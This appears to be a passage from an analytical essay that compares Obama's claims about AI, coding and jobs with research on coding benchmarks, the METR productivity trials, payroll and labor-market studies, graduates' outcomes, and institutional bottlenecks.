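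Trump's argument also leaves out risks that don't depend on which country is ahead. An American lead might help against a hostile state, but it wouldn't stop American employers from replacing staff or American voters from sharing deepfakes. In the published passages from the fundraiser, Obama didn't ask for a slowdown. He was more cautious on that point than Amodei, whose call for a slower pace Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported.

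Sargent (2026) criticized the Democrats from the other direction in *The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI*, published in The New Republic. He thought most of them had roughly the right position on AI but that their arguments were "way too narrow to dramatize the real stakes". Obama's advice to talk about children and jobs could be open to the same criticism, though his claim in Erie that a few companies will decide everyone's fate is much broader. Obama may have had a tactical reason for the narrower argument. He had told the young European leaders to keep to a short list of issues that people already cared about, and voters worried about their jobs may be more receptive to a plan for those jobs than to a warning about the fate of humanity.

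## How his claims about coding and jobs compare with the evidence

Obama's estimate that AI models could outdo 60 to 70 percent of coders is hard to check because it would require giving people and models the same test. His predictions about jobs are even harder to check because he rarely gave dates or numbers. But researchers have since measured how well models code, how much time they save programmers and which workers companies have stopped hiring.

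### Coding ability

SWE-Bench, the best-known software test of the time, gives a model real problem reports from software projects and checks whether its fixes pass the projects' own tests. It does not compare models with human coders. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of SWE-Bench problems in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. The 2024 figure is close to Obama's. He, or someone he talked to, may have misread a share of problems as a share of coders, but that is a guess.

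The same paper cites a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI could match or outperform up to 47 percent of industry professionals. This is closer to Obama's comparison and gives some support to his view that the pattern would spread beyond coding. However, both benchmarks use self-contained tasks that someone has already defined. In April 2025 his estimate was plausible for tasks like these, but there was no good evidence that it held for a programmer's whole job.

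A controlled trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also provided evidence that AI tools could slow good programmers down. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and Obama spoke at Hamilton during it. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large projects into pieces of an hour or two. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

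That result counts against Obama's remark that the best coders would use AI to augment their work, at least for early 2025. It is less relevant to his ranking, because METR timed people working with AI and did not compare AI with them. The choice of tasks may also have made AI look worse than it was. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant reported holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large open-ended ones where it might have helped more. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

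METR began a second trial in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, warn that these estimates are unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who refused may be the ones it helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The true speedup was probably larger than the estimates, by an unknown amount.

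By late 2026 METR was comparing newer models with older ones. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This small test on a single task can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But because changing the model alone made participants 1.8 times as fast, the trial of early 2025 is a poor guide to the present. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that progress is also getting harder to measure. Obama was right about the direction of change, though his claims about coding came early.

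### From tasks to jobs

AI's skill at coding could lead to lost jobs, but that depends partly on how much demand for software grows. Suppose that 100 coders spend 40 percent of their hours on tasks that AI takes over. The same output then needs only 60 coders. But if software becomes cheaper and customers want two thirds more of it, the work again needs 100 coders (60 × 5/3 = 100), so nobody has to be laid off, although everybody's job has changed.

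The share of coders that a model can beat appears nowhere in this calculation. What matters is the share of hours that AI takes over and how much demand grows, and the growth needed to keep everyone employed rises steeply as AI takes over more:

| Share of hours AI takes over | Coders needed for the same output | Growth in demand that keeps all 100 employed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 67% |
| 60% | 40 | 150% |
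| 90% | 10 | 900% |

The example overstates the savings from AI by assuming that its work takes no human time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into more software or changes in employment. With AI agents, code review held back the gains. Programmers check each other's changes before the company uses them, and these reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more changes back for revision. If checking AI's code took the hours of 10 coders in the example, the company would need 70 people for the same output, and demand would have to grow by only 43 percent to keep all 100.

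Dario Amodei, whose warning about entry-level jobs Obama shared in May 2025, made a similar argument about demand a year later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox at a press briefing on 5 May 2026. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist, observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the remaining 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive.

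As the last row of the table shows, if everyone becomes ten times as productive, customers must want ten times as much work to keep everyone busy. That much growth is imaginable for software, where companies have long lists of things they would build if they could afford to, but harder to imagine for audits. Even if demand grows enough, the new work may go to other people. Lichtenberg's example is a law firm whose partners gain from cheaper services while its first-year associates lose the document review they used to do.

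Amodei also said that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies", which could cause a big disruption. Demand needs time to grow, so this caveat removes much of the reassurance. Lichtenberg wonders whether Amodei had changed his mind or had found that gloomy forecasts were hurting Anthropic politically. The company still outlined three levels of disruption to American jobs in September, and Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, took the headline figure and its four-year horizon from that work. A scenario is a weaker claim than a forecast, but one in five of all white-collar jobs may be as many jobs as half of the entry-level ones, so the possible loss had not clearly shrunk.

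### Employment records

The best evidence for Obama's concern about young workers comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare workers in occupations more exposed to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. The November 2025 edition of their paper found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to those in less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The researchers controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a bad year at a few large employers can't explain the result.

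The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the records to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19 percent. Mainly because companies are hiring fewer of these young people, their employment is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI mainly as a substitute for human work. Where they use it mainly to complement human work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

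That pattern fits Obama's distinction at Hamilton between routine coding and work that AI augments. It fits less well with his harsher claim in Erie that the average person in these occupations would face replacement. So far the gap appears among beginners and not among experienced workers, and most experienced workers must be average too.

Critics of the AI explanation point to interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and made expansion more expensive, and to technology companies that hired too many people during the pandemic. The payroll gap persists when the researchers control for exposure to higher rates, and when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings descriptive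 indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

They also found no widespread job displacement across the economy, as did researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, who track the mix of occupations. Writing for Brookings, the Yale researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. They found broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found the mix changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the change had sped up before AI was in wide use.

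*One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Yale researchers still saw no major unemployment from AI and compared its effect to that of the internet's early days. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* adds that spells of unemployment in highly exposed occupations had not lengthened. Measures like these can easily miss a hiring freeze for beginners, because 22-to-25-year-olds are a small part of any occupation and older colleagues keep its total steady. But the findings do count against Obama's claims about speed. He expected AI to cause more disruption than the internet, and within a few years, but it was not yet affecting total employment any faster than the internet had.

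In November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) described a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US with a larger estimate. The report found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million predicted by the 2005–19 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Like the payroll study, the report attributes the gap to people whom companies never hired. It lists AI, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

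AI is unlikely to explain the beginning of that decline. In 2023 the best systems could solve fewer than one in twenty SWE-Bench problems, so few companies could have had software capable of replacing an office worker. The decline also began soon after a hiring boom, as it would if companies had over-hired. The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace for years after 2019.

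A comparison between industries is more informative. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. Interest rates alone would not obviously affect entry-level hiring more than other hiring, but some of the industries that use AI most also hired heavily during the pandemic.

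RAISE US has a stake in how AI affects jobs. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that the group started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. That doesn't make its count wrong, but the group has a reason to look for job losses because it exists to prepare for them.

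AI could also hurt workers without reducing employment. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude models to measure exposure. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in the most exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. The loss was concentrated among the lowest earners, with no significant effect on top earners. This is consistent with the "winner take all economy" that Obama described in Hartford. But it conflicts with the payroll study, which found that employment adjusted and base pay did not. The studies measure exposure differently and cover different workers, and until someone reconciles them, neither is firm evidence about wages.

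### Graduates and the liberal arts

In Erie, Obama pointed to new graduates' trouble finding work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for AI's effect a year later in a monthly government survey of households. They used data from June to August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer and they thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show.

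Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate almost two percentage points higher, but it still had not risen significantly. The researchers found some evidence that graduates' unemployment was related to how easily an occupation's work can be done remotely, which is another possible explanation for trouble in office jobs.

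*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, looks at graduates by major and at their earnings as well as their employment. Among new graduates with the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Such losses may not show up in an average for all graduates, or in an unemployment rate, which doesn't count a computer science graduate working in a shop as unemployed. These findings are the closest support for what Obama said in Erie, but he spoke of graduates in general, and the clearest losses are in exposed subjects.

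It also gives some support to his advice that most students would be better off with a liberal arts education, since a degree in an exposed subject has lost some of its value. But students choosing a subject need to know how much each one pays, and the 13 percent fall measures only the change in pay. A subject that paid far more than history may still pay more after such a fall.

### Institutions and the pace of change

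Models improved at coding faster than employment changed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a reason in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The code reviews that Chen and Stratton measured are the same kind of bottleneck on a smaller scale.

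At Hamilton, Obama went straight from what models can do to what would happen to professions, without considering liability, demand or regulation. In radiology, his example in Erie, AI may read scans very well, but a hospital still has to decide who answers for a missed tumor before it can do without the radiologist. Faster readings may also lead doctors to order more scans. In law, Kapoor and colleagues count bans on legal advice from AI among the barriers that keep people from benefiting from the technology, but these bans also protect lawyers from the disruption Obama predicted.

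They also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The things Obama said AI could not yet do as well as people, such as inspiring a child or building a team, are also open-ended. The rejected papers are only indirect evidence about those tasks, and weaker still for compassion, since a model may write a kind message without being able to plan a study.

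Bottlenecks can also ease if companies learn to let AI check code, or if new firms organize around AI from the start and take business from those that don't. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the payroll researchers first reported it in August 2025, so some employers are already adjusting. At Hamilton, Obama gave societies five or ten years before they would have to reorganize. That timeline fits slow-moving institutions better than his remark in Erie that AI was coming "over the next few years" does.
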